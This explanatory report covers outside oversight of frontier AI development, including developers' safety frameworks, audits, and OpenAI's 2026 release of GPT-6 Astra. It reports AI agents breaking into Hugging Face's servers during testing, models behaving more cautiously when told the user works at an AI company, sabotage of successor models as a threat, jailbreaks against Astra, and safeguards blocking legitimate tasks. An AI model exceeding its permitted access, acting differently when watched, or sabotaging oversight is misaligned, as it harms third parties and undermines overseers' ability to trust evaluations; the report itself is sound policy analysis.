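# Outside oversight of the training and release of frontier AI models

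## How a frontier model is released and what outside review means

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train such models, and each mostly decides for itself when a model is safe enough to train further, use inside the company and offer to the public. Outside oversight means any arrangement that gives somebody else a part in those decisions, whether a testing organisation, an auditor, a regulator or a court. Some arrangements are based on developers' promises, and others on laws in the European Union and a few American states. Bills in the US Congress would go further than these laws.

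How much an outsider can achieve depends a good deal on timing. As a model moves from its first training run towards public release, its developer learns more about what the model can do but has fewer ways to withdraw it.

### From the first training run to the public

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer gathers and filters an enormous body of text, images and other data. Tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips then process the data for weeks or months, adjusting the model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its behaviour. The result is a base model, which has broad abilities but no training yet in what to refuse. At this stage, the developer knows little about the model's dangers. It can draw inferences from earlier models, but some abilities appear that nobody predicted. The developer can still reverse almost everything by stopping the run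 and deleting the weights, though it loses the money spent. If someone has stolen a copy of the weights, the developer cannot delete that copy.

Later training, called post-training, turns the base model into something people can use. Engineers train it on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs they want and penalises the ones they don't. They alternate between training and testing, so they learn more about the model's dangers as they go. The chances of harm also grow, because developers give models software tools and long tasks well before release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused part of its frontier training for two weeks after AI agents it was testing in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A developer can go back to an earlier copy of its model, but that doesn't undo what the model did to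 another company's servers.

Developers can also discover dangers late. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated 7 August 2026, the company concluded the night before that it could no longer rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the highest level of hacking ability in its own rules. It based this conclusion on tests over the previous few days and expert assessments.

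Employees often use a model before the public does. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Safeguards on internal models are often weaker. Companies keep "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and an internal model may have permission to read the company's private code or launch training runs. The developer can monitor the model and switch it off, but the code it has written and its contributions to its successor will probably remain. Outsiders see almost nothing of this use, because there are no customers to report problems and no independent researchers testing the model. Kwon and Casper argue that this should worry even people who care only about public products, because the models a company uses internally shape the ones it later sells. Their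 argument gets stronger as developers hand more of their research to AI. Some developers do set conditions on internal use. The protections that OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists for Astra and similar models include an alignment test, which checks whether the model acts as people intend and can block internal use.

Tests then inform the decision to release the model. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that testers put questions or scenarios to the model and analyse its responses, some looking for dangerous abilities and others for bad behaviour. The developer now knows more about the model than at any earlier point, but this knowledge comes from artificial settings. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make such results informative outside the settings tested.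 At this stage, the developer can still delay, retrain or shelve the model.

A developer can release a model in several ways, and the choice strongly affects what it can later undo. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) mentions gradual release, gated access and hosted access. If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, it can tighten the safeguards, ban a user or withdraw the model. It cannot recall what users have already obtained, and rivals may have trained cheaper models on the outputs. If it publishes the weights, it loses even the ability to withdraw the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks from published weights as spreading internationally and irreversibly, and the safeguards as relatively easy to remove. *The problem with DeepSeek*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, gives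 a precedent. Users of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 could make child sexual abuse material with it, which came to light only after release. The model was eventually withdrawn, but copies continued to circulate widely.

The developer sees real use and real incidents only after release, and it keeps changing the product by retraining the model, connecting new tools or adjusting filters. A review that ends on release day misses all of this, and its findings go out of date. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that a conclusion that was accurate when an auditor reached it may mislead within days or weeks.

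### Thresholds, safeguards and release standards

Almost every arrangement for deciding on release uses the term "capability threshold", which means a level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become due. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity is a fairly precise example. A model meets it if, without human intervention, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them. A model also meets it if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had become its first model to meet the threshold.

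A safeguard is a measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as training it to refuse harmful requests, monitoring for misuse, or encrypting saved copies of the weights. A release standard is the set of conditions a model must meet before people outside the developer may use it.

Applying a release standard requires judgement. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5 per cent is not the share of attacks that would succeed, because there are other safeguards besides refusals. But figures like these do not determine how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", which depends mostly on what counts as sufficient. The company both wrote the standard and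 decided that Astra met it.

### Evaluation, audit, approval and investigation

Public discussion tends to conflate several kinds of outside review. In September 2026, for example, the heads of six American technology companies signed a pledge at the White House to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". This wording treats auditors and evaluators as interchangeable, although they do different jobs.

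An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. In its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, found that the near-final model beat every model it had previously tested on three of its four knowledge benchmarks. This finding is useful but not binding, so OpenAI could release the model whatever the score.

An audit checks whether a developer meets a stated standard and whether its claims are true. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to non-public information and to examine the whole company as well as the model, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. Illinois law will require large frontier developers to undergo a yearly audit by an independent third party from 2028, according to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for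 Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. When the standard is a developer's own rules, the developer can pass the audit by following them faithfully, even if they are lax.

Under an approval system, an activity is forbidden until a public authority permits it. An American drug company may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, and Kwon and Casper point out that the agency sees detailed trial plans and results before and during testing. By contrast, they argue, AI regulation imposes duties mainly when a developer releases a system.

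An investigation tries to establish how an incident happened. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that outside evaluators carried one out after the Hugging Face break-in. Investigators have an advantage over testers because they study real events instead of guessing which ones to simulate. Their findings come too late to prevent the incident but can prevent a repeat.

### The developer's judgement and the outsider's

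Developers know their models best, but the obvious worry about leaving these decisions to them is commercial pressure. Brundage and colleagues describe a structural conflict of interest, in which a company competing on capability and speed must also decide when its own product is too risky to sell, and safety teams come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early. They also describe groupthink, the tendency of close-knit teams to explain warnings away. Developers do sometimes restrain themselves. OpenAI paused training in 2026, presumably to its own disadvantage, though it also decided when to resume.

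A second problem, which would remain even if managers were perfectly honest, is that the developer collects the revenue from a release while much of the possible damage falls on people who never agreed to the risk and may never have used the product. Hugging Face, for example, had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test. A company that weighs only its own gains and losses will accept more risk than the public would. Even if it tries to weigh everyone's, it has to guess how much risk other people would accept.

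Outsiders also have trouble checking what developers tell them. After the break-in, OpenAI said, based on tests it ran afterward, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. That may be right, but readers can't repeat the tests. A developer's silence is even harder to interpret. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its model v3.2 in December 2025, Transformer found no mention of safety testing in the accompanying document and could not tell whether DeepSeek had skipped the tests or had run them without reporting them.

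Outsiders would not necessarily judge a model better than its developer, partly because they know less about it. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, and that documents alone are useless to an auditor, however many there are. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) reports his remarks and an experiment by the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, whose researchers kept the tasks the same and varied who the model was told it was talking to. The effects were small on average, but the answers tended to be more cautious when the model was told that the user worked for an AI company. This is at least as much a problem for developers as for outside reviewers, because developers' own staff may see the model at its best. An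 outside tester working from a company account could have the same problem.

Time also limits outside review. NPR found that SecureBio had agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test Astra before release but got four, although AEF-1, the evaluators' own voluntary standard, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio cut the scope of its work. Outside review is slow by the industry's standards, and reviewers can't be as thorough in a few days as in a month. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blames the companies' bargaining power and wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Such laws could plausibly secure time and access, but they would not by themselves produce enough people with the right expertise.

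Some evidence suggests that outside review is useful even under these conditions. Brundage and colleagues cite pre-release testing by two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which found safety problems that developers then fixed. But these developers had given the testers access and were willing to act on their findings. What happens with an unwilling developer depends on legal powers and can't be learned from testing.

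### Seven questions for any arrangement

The arrangements in force or under discussion differ in many ways, and labels such as "independent" or "mandatory" don't capture most of the differences. Seven questions reveal them.

1. Who is covered? A rule can pick out models by the computing power used in training, developers by their size, or systems by what they can do. Brundage and colleagues prefer capability, and count as frontier any system no more than a year behind the best. Training compute is easier to measure, but it misses gains that come from letting a finished model work longer on each problem.

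2. At which moments does the rule apply? It may bite before training, at internal deployment, at release or after each major change. Wording matters here. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examined more than 20 legal texts and found that in most of them the word "deploy" could extend beyond public or commercial release.

3. Who writes the standard? A developer that writes its own can also rewrite it. Kalkar and colleagues would have lawmakers set the criteria for which systems need independent review, and would keep the reviewers from deciding which risks deserve regulation.

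4. What evidence is shown, and to whom? The possibilities run from a published summary to raw test results, source code and interviews with staff. Full publication has a cost, since details of a safeguard can help someone defeat it. Brundage and colleagues suggest complete reports for company boards and in some cases regulators, with redacted versions for everyone else.

5. Who checks, and who chooses and pays the checker? In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025), Koivula and Tlaie recall the auditor Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron and looked away from signs of fraud. Money is only one form of dependence. METR, a nonprofit evaluator that says it takes no payment from AI companies, has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with them.

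6. Who can stop the model? Often only the developer can. An authority or court may have the power to issue a stop order, a binding instruction to halt training, use or release, and under an approval regime the authority need only withhold its permission. A reviewer who can do no more than publish has to hope that somebody else will act. For a model with open weights, the power to stop release is worth very little a day late.

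7. What follows a breach? The answer may be bad publicity, a fine, a lawsuit or nothing at all. California has sued OpenAI, and ITPro quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calling the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". The size of a penalty matters as well as its existence, because a developer that expects to earn more from an early release than it would lose in court may treat the fine as a cost of business.

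## The developers' own safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which capabilities are dangerous, which safeguards those capabilities require and who decides. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first framework that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers that have published one.

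In their safety frameworks, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, each name a few ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe, set a capability threshold for each, and test their models against those thresholds. The companies differ in how firmly they commit to the safeguards required when a model crosses a threshold, and in how much they let outsiders see. The latest published versions as of December 2026 appear to be Anthropic's from July 2026, Google DeepMind's from April 2026 and OpenAI's from April 2025.

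### Anthropic's four thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist to design and deploy, from start to finish, a new weapon with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and specialists who number perhaps in the hundreds worldwide.

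A third threshold covers sabotage by the models themselves. It applies to models that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly do something that irreversibly raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects such models to appear first inside AI companies, where they could tamper with their successors' training or with evidence about their own safety.

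The fourth threshold, automated research, has two alternative tests. A model meets the first if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is met if the pace of AI progress doubles, or Anthropic expects it to, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Doubling means two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, if a normal year multiplies the effective scale of AI development by 9, a year at the doubled pace would multiply it by 81.

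None of the four thresholds is about hacking, although hacking was what went wrong when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two lists nearly match at CB-1, where Anthropic promises to maintain its "ASL-3" protections. These include classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers), access controls, rewards for people who find ways round the safeguards, and security for the weights. The lists differ more at CB-2, where Anthropic would extend protections of the same strength to more kinds of use and share policy recommendations with governments. It recommends that the industry make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat the safeguards or steal the model. This would probably take security close to level 4 on a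 five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, which Anthropic does not promise to reach.

The lists differ most at the fourth threshold. Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for problems, run systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and fund ambitious security research. But it says that it alone cannot guarantee the safety of AI this advanced. This admission is unusually candid and lets readers see roughly how far the plan falls short of what the company thinks the risk requires.

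### Who decides at Anthropic

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models, including some that only its employees use. Its own experts draft the report and other employees criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the company's safety policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release goes ahead. They share the decision afterwards with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors.

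External review is compulsory only if the trust asks for it, which it has had the power to do since April 2026, or if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out too much for a reader to meaningfully judge its conclusions. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see an almost complete report and can publish their disagreements, but they cannot delay anything. Anthropic sends them the report within a week of giving it to the board and asks for comments within 30 days, so by default they start work after the chief executive has decided. The company says it will try to move towards finishing external review before the board and trust look at the report.

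Anthropic also commissions an outside audit roughly once a year of whether it followed its own procedures, but the audit does not cover whether its decisions were good.

Employees may be a stronger check than either. They can report suspected violations anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. At least 200 employees also receive the unredacted Risk Report. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance received it. Anthropic restricted access because some information had become too sensitive to share across a growing company, which is reasonable, but fewer people can now notice if the public version is misleading.

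### Claude Opus 5.5 and the weapons thresholds

In September 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The CB-1 finding changed little, since the company had already committed to keeping its ASL-3 protections. The CB-2 finding mattered more, because reaching that threshold would have required Anthropic to apply the wider protections and to discuss in its next Risk Report whether it was meeting its own, much more demanding recommendation for the industry.

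The policy specifies what Anthropic must publish about such a finding. A Risk Report must give evaluation results, describe the safeguards and how well they work, and estimate the remaining risk. These reports don't come out with each model. For a release between reports, Anthropic must provide a separate risk analysis only if it determines that the new model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. Otherwise, readers depend on the system card, the document that developers usually issue with a new model.

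Outsiders can check some of this. Anyone can read the definition of CB-2 and see that Anthropic revised it in May 2026, four months before applying it to Opus 5.5. In its version history, Anthropic (2026) explains the revision as a way "to better track the threat model of concern" and provides a marked-up text, so readers can judge whether the threshold rose or fell. Independent researchers can also test the safeguards by trying to trick the public model into giving forbidden help.

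The judgement that the model falls short of CB-2 is far harder to check. The threshold covers what the model could contribute if its safeguards failed, but the public can use it only with the safeguards on. The most informative test questions may be too dangerous to publish. Even with full access, nobody can run the decisive experiment, which would require a team to design and deploy a new weapon of mass destruction. Assessors have to use indirect evidence, such as knowledge tests and expert opinion, to infer whether the model could replace a handful of specialists. Two competent assessors could disagree about the same results.

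Anthropic has admitted to a similar difficulty with another threshold. In February 2026, it concluded that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised to do for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This seems a sensible way to handle a doubtful case, because less then depends on whether the model has crossed the threshold.

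A finding on chemical and biological weapons never makes external review compulsory by itself, even when the judgement is close. The trust could have asked for a review of the Opus 5.5 judgement, but Anthropic did not have to commission one.

### The pledge to pause

In earlier versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic made a firmer promise not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards. Version 2.2, from May 2025, allowed the company to deploy or store a model if it was far enough below the next threshold, or if it was above the threshold and the required safeguards were ready. But if Anthropic couldn't introduce the safeguards at once, it could reduce the risk to "acceptable levels" by other means in the meantime.

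Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general pledge. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) stressed new measures for transparency and accountability, and the Risk Reports do give outsiders more to read. But the company now makes its own progress conditional on adequate safeguards in only two situations.

If Anthropic has a model past the automated-research threshold, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as long as necessary to build a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will do so only while it believes it has a significant lead. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can already make that argument, it will delay until it matches their overall standard.

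Neither promise covers the case in between, where Anthropic has a rival close behind and the rival is careless. Anthropic promises no delay there, though this is arguably the most dangerous situation of all. Whether the two promises apply also depends on other companies' secret projects, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell. It made explicit in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it likes. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but outsiders have no way to hold it to that.

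Both promises apply only to models past the automated-research threshold, so when they take effect depends on how Anthropic defines it. In July 2026, the company clarified that the second of its two tests is not met if the overall pace of AI progress stays constant or slows, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic argues that in that case the trend could well continue as before, with no runaway acceleration. This is plausible, but under this test AI could be doing a very large share of the research without triggering either the promises to delay or the external review.

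The February rewrite was the largest in a series of changes. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. It also disclosed that some tests had not been designed to establish a sixfold safety margin mentioned in the old policy, and the new policy dropped that figure. In May 2025, it stopped requiring its ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave reasons each time, and some are good. A rushed evaluation, for example, may well be worse than a late one. Other changes made the policy stricter, including the trust's new powers over external review. But whatever the merits of each revision, the rules give outsiders limited assurance if the company can rewrite them when they become inconvenient.

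### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability and sets a High and a Critical threshold for each.

| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, connected to equipment, completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human intervention |
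| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or carries out novel attacks, without step-by-step human direction |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Acts as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

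OpenAI chose these categories using five criteria, which it based partly on Meta's framework. A risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company had stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI explained that persuasion doesn't fit the criteria and needs solutions across society, and moved it to other policies, such as its ban on using its products for political campaigning. The company may be right that propaganda rarely kills thousands of people at once. But it excluded persuasion mainly because of how it defined severe harm, and a definition that allowed for slow or diffuse damage could have kept persuasion in.

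OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases a High model, and security controls while it develops one. For a model that is High in cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. A Critical model needs sufficient safeguards during development. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards would meet the Critical standard.

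At least on paper, this rule is stricter than anything in Anthropic's current policy. Its weakness is that OpenAI writes the missing standard, so the company can end the halt by publishing a document. The word *sufficiently* is as open to interpretation here as it was in the decision on Astra. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new version clearer than the old one on how tests and safeguards fit together, but objected that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance and that the framework therefore "isn't much of a commitment". The objection seems right, because OpenAI lists many possible safeguards and ways of testing them but never states how confident it has to be that the safeguards work.

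OpenAI starts with automated tests and sets in advance the score on each that counts as a warning sign. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, and the company treats the results as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. A committee of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs the results along with other evidence and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. The group can ask for deeper study, such as laboratory experiments or tests by outside experts. It then recommends whether to release the model, and OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation. A committee of the board oversees the process.

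OpenAI decides whether outsiders evaluate its models, and no outsider can insist on seeing one. The company will have third parties evaluate a model if it thinks the release warrants deeper testing and such testing is "available and feasible". Its advisory group "may opt" to get independent opinions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a separate arrangement from November 2026 that places four organisations inside the company.

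### The rewrite that OpenAI announced

In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, much of the document dated from 2023, and the company's models were approaching or crossing its thresholds. OpenAI said the Hugging Face break-in was only part of the reason for the rewrite. It was also tightening its practice with new monitoring, which Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported would need about 20 per cent more computing.

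OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update its safety framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. But its September announcement that Astra had reached that level still linked to the April 2025 framework. OpenAI appears not to have published an updated version by December.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, describes the company's new practices. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal use and external use, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and monitors all internal use that involves software tools. It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The company says these requirements slow its releases, and it has held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

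OpenAI's practice may therefore be stricter than its written rules. But an outsider checking whether the company follows those rules has to piece them together from an old framework and a series of blog posts that don't fully match it. The framework makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging whether safeguards are sufficient, but OpenAI writes in the November post that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group. This may only be loose wording, but a rewritten framework would clarify the group's role.

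OpenAI has a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit the law in California and the European Union. When it appeared in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. Anthropic also handles legal duties in separate documents.

### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

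Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the same basic design. It identifies capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks without further safeguards, and the company commits to detecting when a model reaches one and to preparing a response in advance. Google DeepMind published the first version in May 2024, becoming the third frontier developer with a framework, after Anthropic and OpenAI.

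*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, describes how the company added a new type of capability level in April 2026 and merged its rules on misaligned models with those on models that do AI research. Combining them makes sense because a model that helps build its successor has unusual opportunities for sabotage, which is also the concern behind Anthropic's third threshold. For models that people could misuse, the company raised its security standard to "Security Level 2+", which is the second level of the RAND scale plus protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Anthropic loosened its standard on insiders in 2025, at least for the most sophisticated ones, so the two companies evidently disagree about how much an employee could do with stolen weights.

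According to the analysis, version 3.1 is an improvement overall, but its new section on governance is thin and the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. Google DeepMind's web page about the document, *The Frontier Safety Framework*, supports this. It provides for involving external parties "where required or appropriate", and where the law does not require their involvement, the company decides whether it is appropriate.

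### When a competitor is less careful

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have provided for the possibility that a rival releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards. If another company's model would help almost anyone plan a biological attack, someone blocked by OpenAI's safeguards could use that model instead. OpenAI's safeguards would then prevent less harm while still costing money and annoying legitimate users, so OpenAI reasons that it might adjust its requirements.

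Before relaxing its safeguards in response to another developer's release, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the developer has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce it publicly. Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support that claim. Under a less-noticed passage of the framework, the Safety Advisory Group also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it judges ordinary safeguards. That passage does not require a public announcement.

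Anthropic's approach is broader and doesn't depend on a particular release by a rival, because since February 2026 it has not promised to meet its strictest standards alone. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. If Anthropic thinks the industry-wide risk is high and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that other developers create risk anyway, it must explain in its Risk Report how its safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to seek regulation. If this reasoning plays a major part in the decision, the board and the trust must approve the report.

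The main objection to such clauses is that they can produce the race they are meant to prevent. OpenAI's clause requires it only to be slightly more careful than the careless rival. A third company with a similar clause could then relax its safeguards too, and each could truthfully say that it added only a little danger, although several small additions may add up to a large one. The reasoning also assumes that people who want to do harm can easily switch models. Some can't, or don't know which model to switch to, and the careless company's model is a poor substitute if it is weaker. Each company also estimates for itself how much harm relaxing its safeguards would do, even though it would profit from relaxing them.

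The developers' argument still has some merit. A company that holds back alone bears the full disadvantage and may not reduce the danger much. The size of the reduction depends on how quickly rivals would catch up and whether they or governments would respond to its example, and nobody has good evidence about either. When Anthropic dropped its pledge, it acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". So it gave up a definite commitment because of a prediction, while OpenAI at least requires a confirmed release before it adjusts its safeguards.

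OpenAI's requirement of a public announcement is valuable for the same reason. Outsiders would learn that the company had lowered its standard and could argue about whether the rival's conduct justified it. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic requires its board and trust to approve a decision that relies heavily on comparisons with rivals, but both bodies are part of Anthropic's own governance.

Going well beyond its own framework, Anthropic thinks the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to govern all relevant frontier developers, deciding which companies must argue for the safety of their systems and which arguments are good enough. This follows from its view that each company's caution depends on what the others do, since a rule that binds all of them would stop any company from using its competitors' behavior to excuse its own.

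### Comparing the frameworks from outside

Outsiders who compare the frameworks work mostly from published text. In the best-known comparison, METR looks for elements that the policies share and reports that all three express an intention to explore accountability mechanisms, such as oversight by boards or third parties. This finding is modest, but the documents leave outside review largely to the developer, so comparing them can show little more.

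METR introduced the idea of such policies and is now one of the four organisations working inside OpenAI. It has relevant expertise, but it is not a detached judge of whether the idea has worked. Its comparison of the policies goes out of date quickly. The edition that lists twelve developers covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which still had the pledge to pause.

More fundamentally, comparing frameworks doesn't show how well developers apply them. A developer can publish an excellent framework and apply it badly, or do better than its text requires, as OpenAI may be doing now. To find out how a framework is applied, somebody has to see the test results, talk to the staff and know what the decision-makers knew at the time.

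## Three release decisions in 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI released a model that it had rated at its highest level of danger for hacking, and later that month it shelved the next version. Anthropic had launched a model in June and withdrawn it three days later because of a US government order. Company documents and news reports show who made each decision, but they give far more detail about OpenAI's release than about the other two decisions.

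### GPT-6 Astra, from 7 August to 3 September

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra and paused any internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules. It promised to test the model with government agencies and selected AI safety organisations. According to Axios's *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company intended to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

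OpenAI then had to find out how well Astra could hack. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a public test in which a model turns known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the score may be inflated, because Astra had probably come across some of these flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used a different one that it remembered. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from 20 flaws that became public more recently. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two previously unreported flaws.

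The company's experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser and an operating system without hints. After 29 hours, it had a working attack on the browser, but the experts realised that their copy lacked some of the protections in the official release. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to that release. It broke into the core of the operating system within 12 hours.

Irregular, an outside company that tests AI models for hacking ability, got somewhat weaker results. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Since the Critical threshold is about hardened targets, OpenAI could have used these results to argue for a lower rating. Instead, it relied on its own experts' findings and confirmed the Critical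 rating on 1 September, which suggests it was not trying to play down what Astra could do.

The release began two days later. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the first users were a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme for cybersecurity work. Paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to get access within days.

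### Why OpenAI's rules allowed the release

Under OpenAI's rules, no rating bars a model from release. A Critical rating only means that the model needs stronger safeguards, so OpenAI still had to decide whether Astra's safeguards were good enough.

OpenAI's staff set out the evidence in an internal report, which the system card summarises without the details that could help attackers. The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on the report, and the company's leadership then determined that the safeguards were sufficient, with nobody outside OpenAI having a vote.

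The main argument for the release was that the public version would be much less capable of hacking than the one OpenAI's experts had tested. With its normal safeguards on, Astra completed only 2.4 per cent of test tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit, a program that demonstrates how to attack a flaw. With Daybreak Blue, a more permissive setting for vetted defenders, it completed 92 per cent. OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access for advanced cybersecurity work. It also accepted that the safeguards could wrongly interrupt ordinary customers' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported.

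The restricted Astra is the same model, so this argument depends on the safeguards working. Four private firms looked for jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards, and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. Unlike ordinary users, the firms could see which layer of the safeguards had blocked an attempt, so their failure is some evidence that the safeguards work. OpenAI's own automated search did find new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop attacks. The company says it has taken measures against them, but nobody knows how many jailbreaks remain.

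OpenAI also had to consider whether Astra might attack something without being asked. To prevent this, OpenAI relies mainly on training the model to stay within its instructions. An automated monitor also reads Astra's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, and can halt a task. The company admits that harmful actions can occur before the monitor halts the task.

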